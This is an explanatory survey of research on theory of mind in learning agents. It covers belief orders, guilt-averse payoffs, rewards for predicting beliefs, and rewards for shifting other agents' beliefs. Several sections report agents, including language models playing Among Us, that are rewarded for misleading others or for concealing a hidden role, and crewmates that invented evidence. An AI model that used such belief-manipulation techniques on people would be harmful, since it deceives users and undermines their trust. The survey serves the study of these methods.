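# Theory of mind in language-model agents: modelling opponents' beliefs and rewarding second-order beliefs

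## What it means to model another agent's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict what they will do. The term comes from research on animals in the late 1970s, and developmental psychologists soon adopted it to study children. Computer scientists now apply it to artificial agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts. When several agents share an environment, much of that feedback depends on what the others do, which in turn depends on what they believe. Some researchers therefore train agents with rewards for predicting what others believe, changing those beliefs, or acting on what others expect.

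The standard test of theory of mind in children is the false-belief test, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. A child who has watched all of this must say where Sally will look for the marble, and the right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false because a child could otherwise predict where she will look just from knowing where the marble is. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, say children develop this understanding at four to six, while Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, says three or four. Researchers disagree about whether passing the test means the same thing for a language model, since its training data may include the story.

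Psychologists also disagree about how people model each other's beliefs. One account, described by Cuzzolin and usually called theory-theory, is that people apply something like a small scientific theory of how minds work. The rival account, simulation, is that people ask what they would do in the other person's position and with that person's beliefs. Cuzzolin complains that research on machines has proceeded without a formal definition of theory of mind, so each group has built a partial model of whatever it took the term to mean. The complaint seems fair, at least about the vocabulary, because the same phrase covers several abilities that an agent can have separately.

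### Predicting an action, inferring a belief, changing a belief

Suppose Anne wants to keep the marble. She may expect Sally to go to the basket because Sally has gone there on ten earlier afternoons. Anne can predict this action without any view about what Sally thinks. Or she may reason that Sally did not see the marble move and so still believes it is in the basket. Both methods give the same prediction here, but they would differ if Sally had seen the move through the window. A prediction based on habit would still be the basket, while one based on Sally's belief would be the box. Finally, Anne may tell Sally that the marble has rolled under the sofa. To change Sally's belief deliberately, Anne must have some idea of what Sally believes now and what would change it. Keller and Eisenmann report that Wimmer and Perner took deception as a sign of theory of mind because the deceiver has to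 treat another person's error as a step in a plan.

Researchers have begun to measure these abilities one at a time. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programmed opponents whose beliefs the experimenters could read at every round. They scored the models' winnings, their forecasts of the opponent's next move and their reports of its beliefs separately, because a model can win by exploiting how often the opponent picks each action, without tracking its beliefs. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) make a different distinction, between social reading (inferring hidden facts about others from their behaviour) and social influence (shaping others' beliefs and decisions by talking to them). They study hidden-role games, in which players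 must work out who is on which side.

An agent can change another's beliefs without deception. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a program that learns a card-sorting rule from a human teacher and estimates what the teacher thinks it has learned. When that estimate differs from what the program has learned, the program tells the teacher. For instance, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to know the rule concerns shape, but that another feature remains possible. In a study with 30 participants, teachers chose more informative cards when the learner gave this kind of feedback.

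An agent can also predict an opponent's moves well without using the predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time. With a win scored as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, playing the best reply to its own predictions would have left it 0.048 points a round short of perfect play. It actually fell 0.971 points short. Random play against such an opponent falls 1 point short on average, so the model's predictions had almost no effect on its play. Newer models may well do better at such a simple game, but the gap shows that predicting a move and acting on the prediction are distinct skills.

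Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to their behaviour. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward that the best possible reply to this particular opponent would have earned minus the reward the agent earned, summed over the rounds. Their definition does not require the agent to contain an explicit model of the opponent's mind. An agent might instead rely on a cue that happens to correlate perfectly with the opponent's belief, and it would play just as well. Low regret therefore does not establish whether the agent represents beliefs.

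### Orders of belief

A first-order belief is about the world, including facts such as who holds which hidden role. A second-order belief is about what another agent believes. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is first-order, and the child's belief about what Sally thinks is second-order. Either can be wrong without the other. In the story, Sally is wrong about the marble, but the child who attributes that mistake to her is right about Sally. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about artificial agents: if another agent's belief is false, a correct second-order belief has to reproduce the error.

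In what psychologists call the second-order version of the test, Sally does look through the window, but Anne doesn't notice, and the question is where Anne thinks Sally will search. It is second-order because Anne's belief is about Sally's belief. The person answering has a belief about Anne's belief, which adds another level.

Papers on artificial agents also differ on where to start counting orders of belief. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, start at zero, so their "first-order" belief is what an agent thinks its partner believes about it. Oguntola and colleagues call a belief of that depth second-order, as do Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. Aitchison and colleagues stop at that depth because earlier work had found little benefit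 in deeper nesting. Comparing the labels alone would wrongly suggest that Nguyen's agents reason less deeply than the others. Cuzzolin reports another usage from work on human–computer interaction, where a person's mental picture of a machine counts as a "first-order model".

| Work | Its own label | What the agent represents | Order as counted here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | zero-order belief | what the partner will do | first |
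| Nguyen and colleagues | first-order belief | what the partner believes the agent will do | second |
| Oguntola and colleagues | second-order belief | what another agent believes about the environment | second |
| Aitchison and colleagues | second-order theory of mind | what others believe about the agent's role | second |
| Xie and colleagues | ToM0 | how the other player tends to act | first |
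| Xie and colleagues | ToM1 | what a ToM0 player has come to expect | second |
| Callaghan and colleagues | second-order theory of mind | what a person thinks the agent knows | third |

The count in the last column starts at one, with beliefs about the world, and it is the one that applies from here on.

### Learning from reward when nobody sees the whole game

Most of the relevant training uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. The agent has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent has observed and done so far. After some actions, the agent receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect over the whole game.

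*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a language model can serve as the policy with little change, using a version of the hidden-role game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who carry out tasks while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. When somebody reports a body, the survivors discuss what they have seen and vote one player out. Each player's history is a text, and the model acts by predicting the next piece of that text, choosing among the moves the game allows at that point.

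Among Us is a partially observed game, meaning that each player sees only part of the situation, in this case the room it is in. This makes beliefs important, because if all players saw everything, they would agree on the facts and have no false beliefs for others to predict or exploit.

The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on the result, for example 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It is a poor teacher of conversation. A game may contain many messages and votes, and one number at the end has to account for them all. Sarkar and colleagues note that a crewmate can vote for the right suspect and still lose, or vote for the wrong one and win because the others knew better. Zhang and colleagues make a similar diagnosis, that the final result mixes an agent's reading of the others with its own talk and with whatever the others decide to do. The usual remedy is an auxiliary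 reward, an extra amount for something other than the result:

r = r_task + λ · r_aux

Here r_task is the game's own reward, r_aux is the added reward, and λ is the weight on the added reward. Some papers call the added reward an intrinsic reward, or describe the method as reward shaping, the broader practice of altering rewards to guide learning. If λ is too large, the agent can learn to pursue the added reward at the expense of winning. To avoid this, Aitchison and colleagues set λ so that the added reward made up roughly a quarter of the agent's reward.

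### A belief as a number

An auxiliary reward that concerns beliefs requires a way of putting a number on a belief, and often also an account of how evidence changes it. Bayes' rule gives such an account. Take an observer, meaning the agent whose beliefs another agent predicts or influences, and suppose that it gives a certain player a 0.2 chance of being the imposter. It now sees the player do something that imposters do with probability 0.6 in that situation and other players with probability 0.3. There are two ways in which this could have come about:

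- The player is the imposter and acted this way: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- The player is innocent and acted this way: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

The observer divides the first number by the total, 0.12/0.36, to get a new belief of one third that the player is an imposter. Although imposters do this twice as often as anyone else, the player is still more likely to be innocent than guilty, because the observer began with only a mild suspicion.

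The imposter needs second-order beliefs to estimate how much this action gave away. It has to guess both the observer's starting suspicion and how the observer thinks imposters behave. If it assumes a starting suspicion of 0.2, it will expect the action to raise the observer's suspicion to one third. But the observer may have seen something earlier, in a room where the imposter did not notice it, and already been at 0.5. The same action then raises the observer's suspicion to 0.30/0.45, or two thirds, which is twice what the imposter expects.

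Real observers need not follow the rule exactly. The observers in Aitchison and colleagues' experiments were neural networks that made no explicit Bayesian calculation, but the researchers still found it effective to assume that they followed the rule. The rule also applies to statements. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a naive listener that assigns probability 1 − ε to any stated fact, where ε is small. If ε is 0.1 and the listener had no view beforehand, a single assertion moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.9, whether or not the assertion is true.

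### What the reward pays for

A prediction reward grows as the agent's estimate of another agent's belief becomes more accurate. Oguntola and colleagues use the negative of the prediction error. If the observer's suspicion is one third, a guess of 0.3 gives a squared error of about 0.001, and a guess of 0.2 gives about 0.018. The reward also affects where the agent chooses to go, because the agent can raise its score by watching the others more closely or by favouring situations in which their beliefs are easy to predict.

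A belief-shift reward depends on how far an agent moves another's belief in a chosen direction, not on accuracy. Sarkar and colleagues add up the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter before and after each message, and reward the speaker with the difference. If a remark moves three crewmates from 0.2 to one third each, the sum rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and the speaker receives 0.4. For the imposter, they reverse the sign, which rewards leading others away from the truth. The mechanism itself does not favour honesty. Even the crewmates, who are rewarded for moving others towards the truth about the imposter, sometimes invented evidence to do so.

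With a belief-dependent payoff, the value of an outcome to an agent depends partly on what the agent thinks others believe or expect. The main example is guilt aversion, the tendency to suffer from letting others down. In the design of Nguyen and colleagues, an agent estimates how much its partner expects to receive, and if the partner receives less, the agent loses an amount proportional to the shortfall. If the agent thinks its partner expects 4 points, the partner gets 1, and the agent's sensitivity to guilt is 0.5, the agent loses 1.5 points. If it had thought the partner expected nothing, it would have lost nothing from the same result. The estimate therefore affects which action is best, even though the agent earns no bonus for estimating the expectation correctly or for altering it.

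### Who computes the belief

All these rewards require a value for the observer's belief, but the designs differ in how they obtain it. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the agent keeps a running estimate of what its partner believes and uses it to calculate the guilt subtracted from its reward. In Oguntola and colleagues' design, the agent also produces an estimate, but the training program checks it against the other agents' beliefs, which the program can read directly. This access is necessary only during training, so the agent can later play with strangers, including people, whose beliefs cannot be read directly.

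In Among Us, by contrast, the speaker supplies only the message. Between messages, the game queries every living crewmate about whom it would vote for, and the training program reads the probabilities from the crewmates' own policies. The speaker need not represent what the others think, either before or after it speaks, because over many games it can learn which kinds of message earn reward. Sarkar and colleagues observed, for example, that naming a player tends to make others vote against that player. A speaker could therefore earn a good deal of reward just by learning to name its suspect, though it might also learn to track the others' suspicions.

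Abdulhai and colleagues also use an estimate of the listener's beliefs, but it comes from a separate language model that reads the conversation and the listener's private information. The speaker again doesn't need to represent the listener's beliefs, and the reward is only as good as the separate model's estimate.

The agents of Aitchison and colleagues complicate this division because they use a module for second-order beliefs only during training. The module is trained to estimate what observers believe about an agent's role, and the agent's reward depends on that estimate. It is used only to calculate the reward, and the researchers discard it when training ends. The estimates have shaped the trained agent's policy, which may have absorbed something equivalent to the module or may have kept only the habits that earned reward.

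A higher win rate, or even a measured change in the observers' beliefs, is therefore weak evidence that the trained agent models those beliefs. Better evidence would come from cases like Sally at the window, where what the observer knows has changed but the usual cues have not. An agent that tracks the observer's belief should then act differently, if it had some way of noticing the change, while an agent that relies on good habits will act as before.

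## Two early designs: guilt aversion and belief prediction in small simulated games

Researchers tested belief-related rewards on small simulated agents before they tried them on language models. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues published a design based on guilt, and in 2023, Oguntola and colleagues published one based on predicting beliefs. Their agents chose between two actions or moved around simple two-dimensional worlds, and none used language. The guilt design takes its central formula from economics, where theorists had studied payoffs that depend on beliefs since the late 1980s.

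### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In traditional game theory, a player's utility depends only on how the game ends, not on what anyone expected beforehand. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological games and sequential rationality*, built a framework in which utility can also depend on beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, credit them with pointing out that the traditional theory was ill-equipped for players who care about emotions or other people's opinions. The original framework covered only a player's own beliefs before play began. Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended it to other players' beliefs and to beliefs that change during the game.

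Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, illustrate the idea with a traveller who takes a taxi from a foreign airport. She has M dollars, tips t, and feels guilty if the driver gets less than the amount τ that he expected:

utility = (M − t) − θ · max(0, τ − t)

The number θ is her sensitivity to guilt. Below τ, each dollar she withholds saves her 1 but adds a guilt penalty of θ, so if θ is greater than 1 she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects. For the same ride and with the same money in her wallet, she gives 5 dollars if she thinks he expects 5 and 10 if she thinks he expects 10, so her second-order belief determines the tip.

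*Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) gives the general definition. One player lets another down if the first player's choice leaves the other with less money than he expected before the game. The size of the letdown is this shortfall minus any part that the first player could not have prevented. Simple guilt, as the paper calls it, reduces the first player's utility by that amount multiplied by θ.

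They contrast simple guilt with guilt from blame, in which a player's guilt depends on how much disappointment the other player thinks he meant to cause. In their example, Cleo has 2 dollars, and Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal from her. A lone thief gets both dollars, two thieves get one each, and Cleo is left with nothing if anyone steals. Suppose Cleo expects to keep her money and θ is 1.5. Simple guilt then lowers a lone thief's payoff by 3, which is more than the 2 dollars stolen. But Cleo sees only that the money is gone, so she must divide her suspicion between Ann and Bob, and at least one of them will get no more than half. Blame lowers that person's payoff by at most 1.5, so stealing is still worthwhile. Calculating blame requires beliefs up to the fourth order, while simple guilt requires only the second.

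A player can sometimes infer what the other expects from a single move. In a trust game from the 2020 survey, player A can take a safe 5 or trust player B. If A trusts, B can share, which gives each player 10, or grab 14 and leave A with nothing. B can reason that a sensible A would give up the safe 5 only if A expected at least 5 from trusting. Grabbing would then cause B guilt of at least 5θ, so it is worth at most 14 − 5θ to B. That is less than the 10 from sharing whenever θ is above 0.8.

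The formula also predicts guilt when the other player's expectations are unreasonable, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge. If the taxi driver expects everything in the traveller's wallet, the formula predicts that the traveller will feel guilty for keeping any of it. A real traveller might instead find the driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing.

### Guilt in the Stag Hunt

Nguyen and colleagues put simple guilt into learning agents that play the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In one of their experiments the payoffs were these, with the agent's own payoff first:

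| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| Agent hunts hare | 30, 0 | 20, 20 |

The game has two stable outcomes: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. In either case, neither hunter gains by switching alone. Hunting stag together is better for both, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so ordinary learning agents often settle on hare.

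Each of Nguyen and colleagues' agents keeps three numbers. Let p be the probability that the partner will hunt stag, which is a first-order belief. Let q be the agent's estimate of the probability that the partner assigns to the agent hunting stag, which is a second-order belief. The third number, c, is the agent's confidence in its predictions of the partner. After a game, the agent updates them in this order:

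- It predicts that the partner will choose whatever pays the partner best, given q.
- It moves c a small step towards 1 if the prediction was right and towards 0 if it was wrong.
- It replaces p with (1 − c)p + c if it predicted stag, or with (1 − c)p if it predicted hare.
- It replaces q with (1 − c)q + c if the agent itself hunted stag, or with (1 − c)q if it hunted hare.

If q is 0.8, a partner with that belief would expect 0.8 × 40 = 32 from the stag and 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 from the hare, so the agent predicts stag. If p was 0.6, c is now 0.5 and the agent hunted stag, p rises to 0.8 and q to 0.9. Under these rules, p moves towards what the agent predicted, and the partner's actual choice affects p only through c.

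The agent then works out φ, the payoff it thinks the partner was expecting, by weighting the partner's four possible payoffs by p and q. Here φ = 0.72 × 40 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.18 × 30 + 0.02 × 20 = 34.6. If the partner receives less, the agent's reward falls:

r_guilt = −θ · max(0, φ − r_partner)

The definition in *Guilt in Games* subtracts the part of the shortfall that the agent could not have prevented, but this formula does not. The 2020 survey also omits the subtraction, because the subtracted part does not depend on the player's choice and so does not change which choice is best.

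Guilt matters most when the partner hunts hare. Without it, the agent should hunt hare too and take 20 instead of 0. With φ at 34.6, hunting hare leaves the partner with 20, a shortfall of 14.6, while hunting stag leaves the partner with 30, a shortfall of 4.6. The agent therefore compares 20 − 14.6θ with −4.6θ, and hunting stag is better if θ is above 2. If φ were 25, θ would have to be above 4. If φ were 20 or less, hunting hare would cause no guilt, so no value of θ would make hunting stag better.

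Nguyen and colleagues prove the general version of this result. When φ exceeds the payoff from both hunting hare and θ is large enough, both hunting stag is the only stable outcome in which each player sticks to one choice. The proof also shows that the design can fail when two agents start out expecting little of each other. An agent that often hunts hare assumes its partner has noticed, so it lowers q, which reduces φ and therefore its guilt. Both agents can then keep hunting hare with little guilt.

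In the experiment with these payoffs, the researchers set θ to 200. A shortfall of one point then carried a penalty of five times the largest payoff in the game, and any φ above 20.1 made the stag the better choice. The agents played 500 steps from many combinations of starting probabilities. Those that updated q learned to cooperate more often than guilt-averse agents with a fixed q, which could not account for a partner's rising expectations. The advantage was clearest when both players began with a low probability of hunting stag.

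Another version of the game used a 4 × 4 grid, where the agents had to walk to their prey and the stag moved. Agents that cared only about their own reward did not learn to cooperate, whether they started near the stag or near the hares. When they started near the stag, agents that disliked unequal payoffs did about as well as both types of guilt-averse agent. When they started near the hares, the guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate sooner than the inequality-averse ones, and those that updated q were the quickest. Modelling the partner's beliefs seems to have helped mainly when the agents started near the hares, and much of the benefit came from guilt aversion itself.

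A third environment, Island, adds little on this question. Two agents could collect treasures worth 10 each or attack a beast worth 300, preferably together. Nguyen and colleagues added their guilt mechanism to an existing exploration method, and the agents learned the joint attack sooner. However, they compared the result only with the unmodified method, so the effect of the belief updates cannot be separated from that of guilt.

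The design also relies on two simplifying assumptions. After each game, the environment gives both agents a label showing whether each of them followed a cooperative policy. Each agent also predicts its partner as if the partner cared only about its own payoff, although in most of the experiments the partner was guilt-averse too. Training never compares q with the partner's actual belief, so an agent with a badly wrong estimate would still learn from a guilt penalty based on an expectation its partner doesn't hold.

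### A reward for accurate second-order beliefs

Oguntola and colleagues made the accuracy of these estimates part of the reward. This requires the training program to read each agent's beliefs, which is normally impossible because a neural network turns observations into actions through layers of unlabelled numbers. So they gave the network a belief layer, a set of numbers in the middle that each stand for a particular fact. One number might be the probability that a door is locked. During training, the program compares these numbers with the truth and corrects them, so each becomes the network's best estimate from what it has observed.

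A few chosen facts are rarely enough to decide on an action, so the network also produces a residual, a compressed summary of everything else it has observed. It chooses its action from the beliefs and the residual together. However, the network could also put its information about the door into the residual and not use the belief layer. The beliefs would then still be readable but would not affect what the agent does.

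To prevent this, the training minimises the mutual information between the belief vector b and the residual z. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(B; Z) = D_KL(P_BZ ‖ P_B ⊗ P_Z)

D_KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares how often particular beliefs and residuals occur together with how often they would if they were independent, so it is zero only when they are independent. Since the exact value is hard to calculate, Oguntola and colleagues train a second network to predict the residual from the beliefs. They measure how much better it predicts the residual from beliefs at the same moment than from beliefs paired at random, and penalise the agent for the difference. The method depends on the second network, which may miss a complicated relation between beliefs and residual.

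Each agent also predicts the beliefs of every other agent. It adds a learned correction for each one to its own belief vector, so it starts from the assumption that the others share its beliefs. Suppose a door is locked but agent A thinks it is unlocked. Agent B should have the first-order belief that the door is locked and the second-order belief that A thinks it is unlocked. (The paper prints both of B's beliefs the wrong way round.) B's correction for A has to change "locked" to "unlocked" without changing B's own belief.

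The prediction error then enters the reward:

r = r_task + λ · r_tom

r_tom = −(average error in predicting the other agents' beliefs)

The error is the squared difference for continuous quantities and cross-entropy for discrete ones, such as whether the door is locked. Cross-entropy penalises an agent heavily for giving a low probability to the correct value. The researchers could have corrected these predictions directly, as they did with the first-order beliefs, but they included the prediction error in the reward so that an agent would also have a reason to seek out situations in which others are easy to observe or predict.

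Cross-entropy strengthens this incentive. If A gives the door a 0.5 chance of being locked and B predicts exactly 0.5, the cross-entropy is still 0.69, assuming the program compares the full probabilities. If A gives it a 0.95 chance and B predicts 0.95, the cross-entropy is 0.20. Both predictions are perfect, but B gets a higher reward when A is more confident. B therefore has a reason to seek out confident agents, or to make agents confident.

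Oguntola and colleagues describe their approach as influencing other agents' beliefs, but influence increases the reward only when it makes those beliefs easier to predict. By contrast, Aitchison and colleagues' reward for manipulating beliefs and the speaking reward in Among Us depend directly on how beliefs change. In Oguntola and colleagues' design, the task reward cannot alter the first-order belief layer, so an agent cannot learn to report false beliefs to spoil an opponent's predictions.

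### The physical-deception experiment

The researchers tested the reward in a flat simulated world with two landmarks, two "good" agents and an adversary. One landmark is the target, but neither side starts out knowing which. The good agents can work it out from a signal based on their distances from the target, while the adversary has to infer it from their movements. The good agents get more reward the closer one of them is to the target and the further away the adversary is, so they benefit from misleading the adversary. Each agent's belief layer covers which landmark is the target and how much weight each agent's distance carries in the signal.

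Oguntola and colleagues trained the two sides in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned. The table gives the average reward per episode over five training runs, each started from a different random seed.

| Beliefs and rewards in training | Good agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| First-order beliefs for all | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| Second-order reward for the good agents | 2.760 | −17.78 |
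| Second-order reward for the adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Each side did better when it had the second-order reward, and its opponent did worse. The largest change in the table is in the adversary's score, which fell from −15.17 to −17.78 when the good agents had the reward. The researchers observed that without the reward, each good agent drifted towards a different landmark, which already helps to hide the target. With it, the good agents sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode. An adversary with the reward moved more quickly and decisively to a landmark.

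The evidence behind these differences is thin. The paper, a poster at a 2023 workshop, describes its results as preliminary and its single environment as relatively simple. It reports each arrangement with its best hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. The second-order reward adds another setting to tune, λ, which gives it an extra chance of a lucky combination. The paper calls the improvement significant but reports no statistical test. If the variances it gives are between the five seeds, the good agents' gain of 0.55 is about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce. The adversary's gain of 1.16 is about 3.4 standard errors and is harder to attribute to chance. The printed reward formula for the adversary also penalises it for reaching the target, while the text says it is rewarded for doing so. The text's version makes more sense for the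 game, but readers cannot tell which version the program used.

The adversary's result is statistically stronger than the good agents' result but less informative about theory of mind. The good agents can usually work out where the target is, so the adversary needs to know little more than the target's location to predict their belief about it. This makes its r_tom close to a bonus for finding the target. The good agents' result is a better test of second-order belief because the adversary may well be wrong, and they must predict its error. The paper gives no figures for how accurately any agent predicted the others' beliefs, so it is unclear whether better prediction raised the scores.

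### Learning without access to other agents' beliefs

Oguntola and colleagues did not test their trained agents with strangers. The agents could in principle play with them, but agents that have only ever predicted each other might do worse with anyone else. Ruhdorfer's *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (2023) examines how theory of mind might help agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including people, in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

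Oguntola later wrote a doctoral dissertation, *Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, which focused on using psychological ideas about inferring mental states to make agents interpretable. Other researchers have designed agents without readable beliefs. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) describes agents that infer others' beliefs from observable behaviour alone and use those beliefs when planning. These agents avoided collisions and duplicated less work than agents without this ability.

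A training program never has access to people's beliefs, so an agent that works with people has to infer them. The card-sorting learner of Callaghan and colleagues estimates what its human teacher thinks it knows. It has to learn a rule about one of four features of the cards, such as colour or shape. Cards with one value of that feature go in the first bin, cards with another go in the second, and cards with the third can go in either, which makes 24 possible rules. The teacher places a card, and the learner replies with a statement about what it has understood.

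The learner keeps several models of the teacher, some of which include common errors of reasoning, such as continuing to show typical examples of the rule while neglecting cards that would rule out alternatives, or expecting every reply to be about the rule being taught. After each card, the learner gives more weight to the models that would have predicted it. If these imply that the teacher is wrong about what the learner knows, the learner corrects the teacher. Otherwise it only says how sure it is about some part of the rule. It calculates how much each correction is worth during the lesson and speaks when the value passes a threshold, whereas the agents of 2020 and 2023 acquired their behaviour through reward in training.

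The experiment separated the timing of the corrections from their content. Each of the 30 participants taught three learners. One used the full model. Another had no model of the teacher's beliefs and made two statements about its own confidence whenever the full model would have issued a correction. The third made two such statements at random moments. The researchers scored each card by comparing the information it gave the learner with what the best available card would have given.

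After two-part replies, participants chose more informative cards for the full model than for the second learner (p < 0.0025) or the third (p < 0.003), so the content of the corrections mattered. After single statements, which had the same form for all three, participants taught both the full model and the second learner better than the third. The timing alone was therefore useful, since the second learner could not represent the teacher's beliefs but took its timing from a model that did.

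The practical gains were modest. Participants rated the usefulness of the full model's feedback at 3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others, but they were no more confident that it had understood them and did not finish their lessons significantly faster. Many said they could not tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the task, and note that the model covers only two biases and would require a lot of computation in a more complex setting.

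The researchers also ran the learner with simulated teachers whose errors they had programmed. By the end of a lesson with a biased teacher, the learner assigned a probability of 0.99 to the correct model of that teacher. The human teachers' beliefs could not be checked in this way, so the better choice of cards is only indirect evidence that the learner had those beliefs right.

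## Rewards for changing what observers believe about a hidden role

The card-sorting learner corrects its teacher's mistaken beliefs about it, whereas an imposter in a hidden-role game does better when the other players are wrong about its role. Aitchison and colleagues designed a reward based on this incentive, Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM), and tested it in Rescue the General, a game they built for studying deception. A red team tries to kill a general, a blue team tries to rescue him, and a green team is neutral. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) later used a version with one red player, one green and four blue on a 32 × 32 map. Each player sees only its surroundings. It can move, shoot and, when near a body or a vote button, call a vote.

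Neither paper uses language models. The players are neural networks that take in an image or a list of numbers and output a move, so they can mislead others only by how they act.

### A reward for lowering suspicion

The BBM reward compares two probabilities. One is the probability that a player in the agent's true role would take a given action. The other is the average probability of that action over all the roles the agent might have, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each role is. Their ratio is the Bayes factor:

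ρ = π_true(a | h) / Σ_z π_z(a | h) · b(z)

Here π_z(a | h) is the probability that a player with role z takes action a, and b(z) is the observer's current belief that the agent has that role. The remaining term, h, is the agent's estimate of what the observer thinks the agent can see. The same action can look guilty or innocent depending on h. For example, walking past a body without calling a vote is suspicious if the observer thinks the agent saw the body, but not if the observer thinks a wall hid it.

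By Bayes' rule, the observer's new belief in the true role is its old belief multiplied by ρ. The reward, −log ρ, is the log of the old belief minus the log of the new one, so it is positive when the belief falls and negative when it rises.

The observer from the earlier example gives the agent a 0.2 chance of being the imposter. An action that imposters take with probability 0.6 and innocent players with probability 0.3 has an average probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. So ρ is 0.6/0.36, and the reward, using natural logs, is about −0.51. Another action, which imposters take with probability 0.1 and innocent players with probability 0.4, has an average probability of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34. In this case ρ is 0.1/0.34, the reward is about +1.22, and the observer's suspicion falls from 0.2 to about 0.06.

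An imposter can't rely on always taking the reassuring action, because it is reassuring only because imposters rarely take it. Suppose both kinds of player take the one remaining action with probability 0.3, so it earns nothing. An imposter that acts according to these likelihoods then earns an average of 0.6 × (−0.51) + 0.1 × 1.22 = −0.18 per action.

If the likelihoods match how the imposter really behaves, the average equals −D_KL between the imposter's policy and the average policy, which is never positive. It reaches its maximum of zero only when the imposter acts exactly as innocent players do. BBM therefore mainly pushes an agent to blend in. An imposter must sometimes do things that innocent players don't, such as shooting the general, so the weight on the reward determines how much game performance it gives up to stay hidden.

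The logarithm also gives the same reward, 0.69, for halving suspicion from 0.8 to 0.4 as for halving it from 0.02 to 0.01, although the larger fall is much more likely to save the agent in a vote.

Aitchison and colleagues found that BBM made agents better at deceiving others and improved their results in the game. Sane and colleagues object that BBM considers one action at a time and always rewards concealment. An agent might gain from being recognised, for example by a teammate who does not know its role.

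An earlier design, in *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018), avoids the fixed direction by making the reward depend on the adversary's belief as well as on the state and the agent's action. Robbers earn a positive reward for reaching their true goal if the adversary is wrong about which goal they want, and a negative one if the adversary is right. The adversary's belief matters here only because it affects the reward at the goal, but someone still has to specify in advance what each belief is worth.

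### Shaping an opponent that learns

Sane and colleagues' method, D-BOS, learns the value of beliefs from the game's own reward. Its structure comes from opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to change how another agent learns or updates, for its own later benefit. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. Whereas an ordinary learning agent treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings, a LOLA agent accounts for how its own behaviour affects what the other player learns.

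Their main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A player scores higher in any single round by defecting, but over many rounds both players do better if each gives the other a reason to cooperate.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' expected total rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the learning step that it expects the opponent to take next. If the opponent is an ordinary learner, that step is η∇_θ₂V₂, and the LOLA update is approximately:

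Δθ₁ = δ ∇_θ₁V₁ + δη (∇_θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂V₂

δ and η are the sizes of the two players' learning steps. The part before the plus sign is the ordinary learning step. In the added part, ∇_θ₂V₁ measures how a change in the opponent's policy would affect the agent, and ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would change the opponent's learning step. If the agent cooperates after the opponent cooperates and defects after the opponent defects, the opponent's next learning step will favour cooperation more. The added part pushes the agent towards such behaviour.

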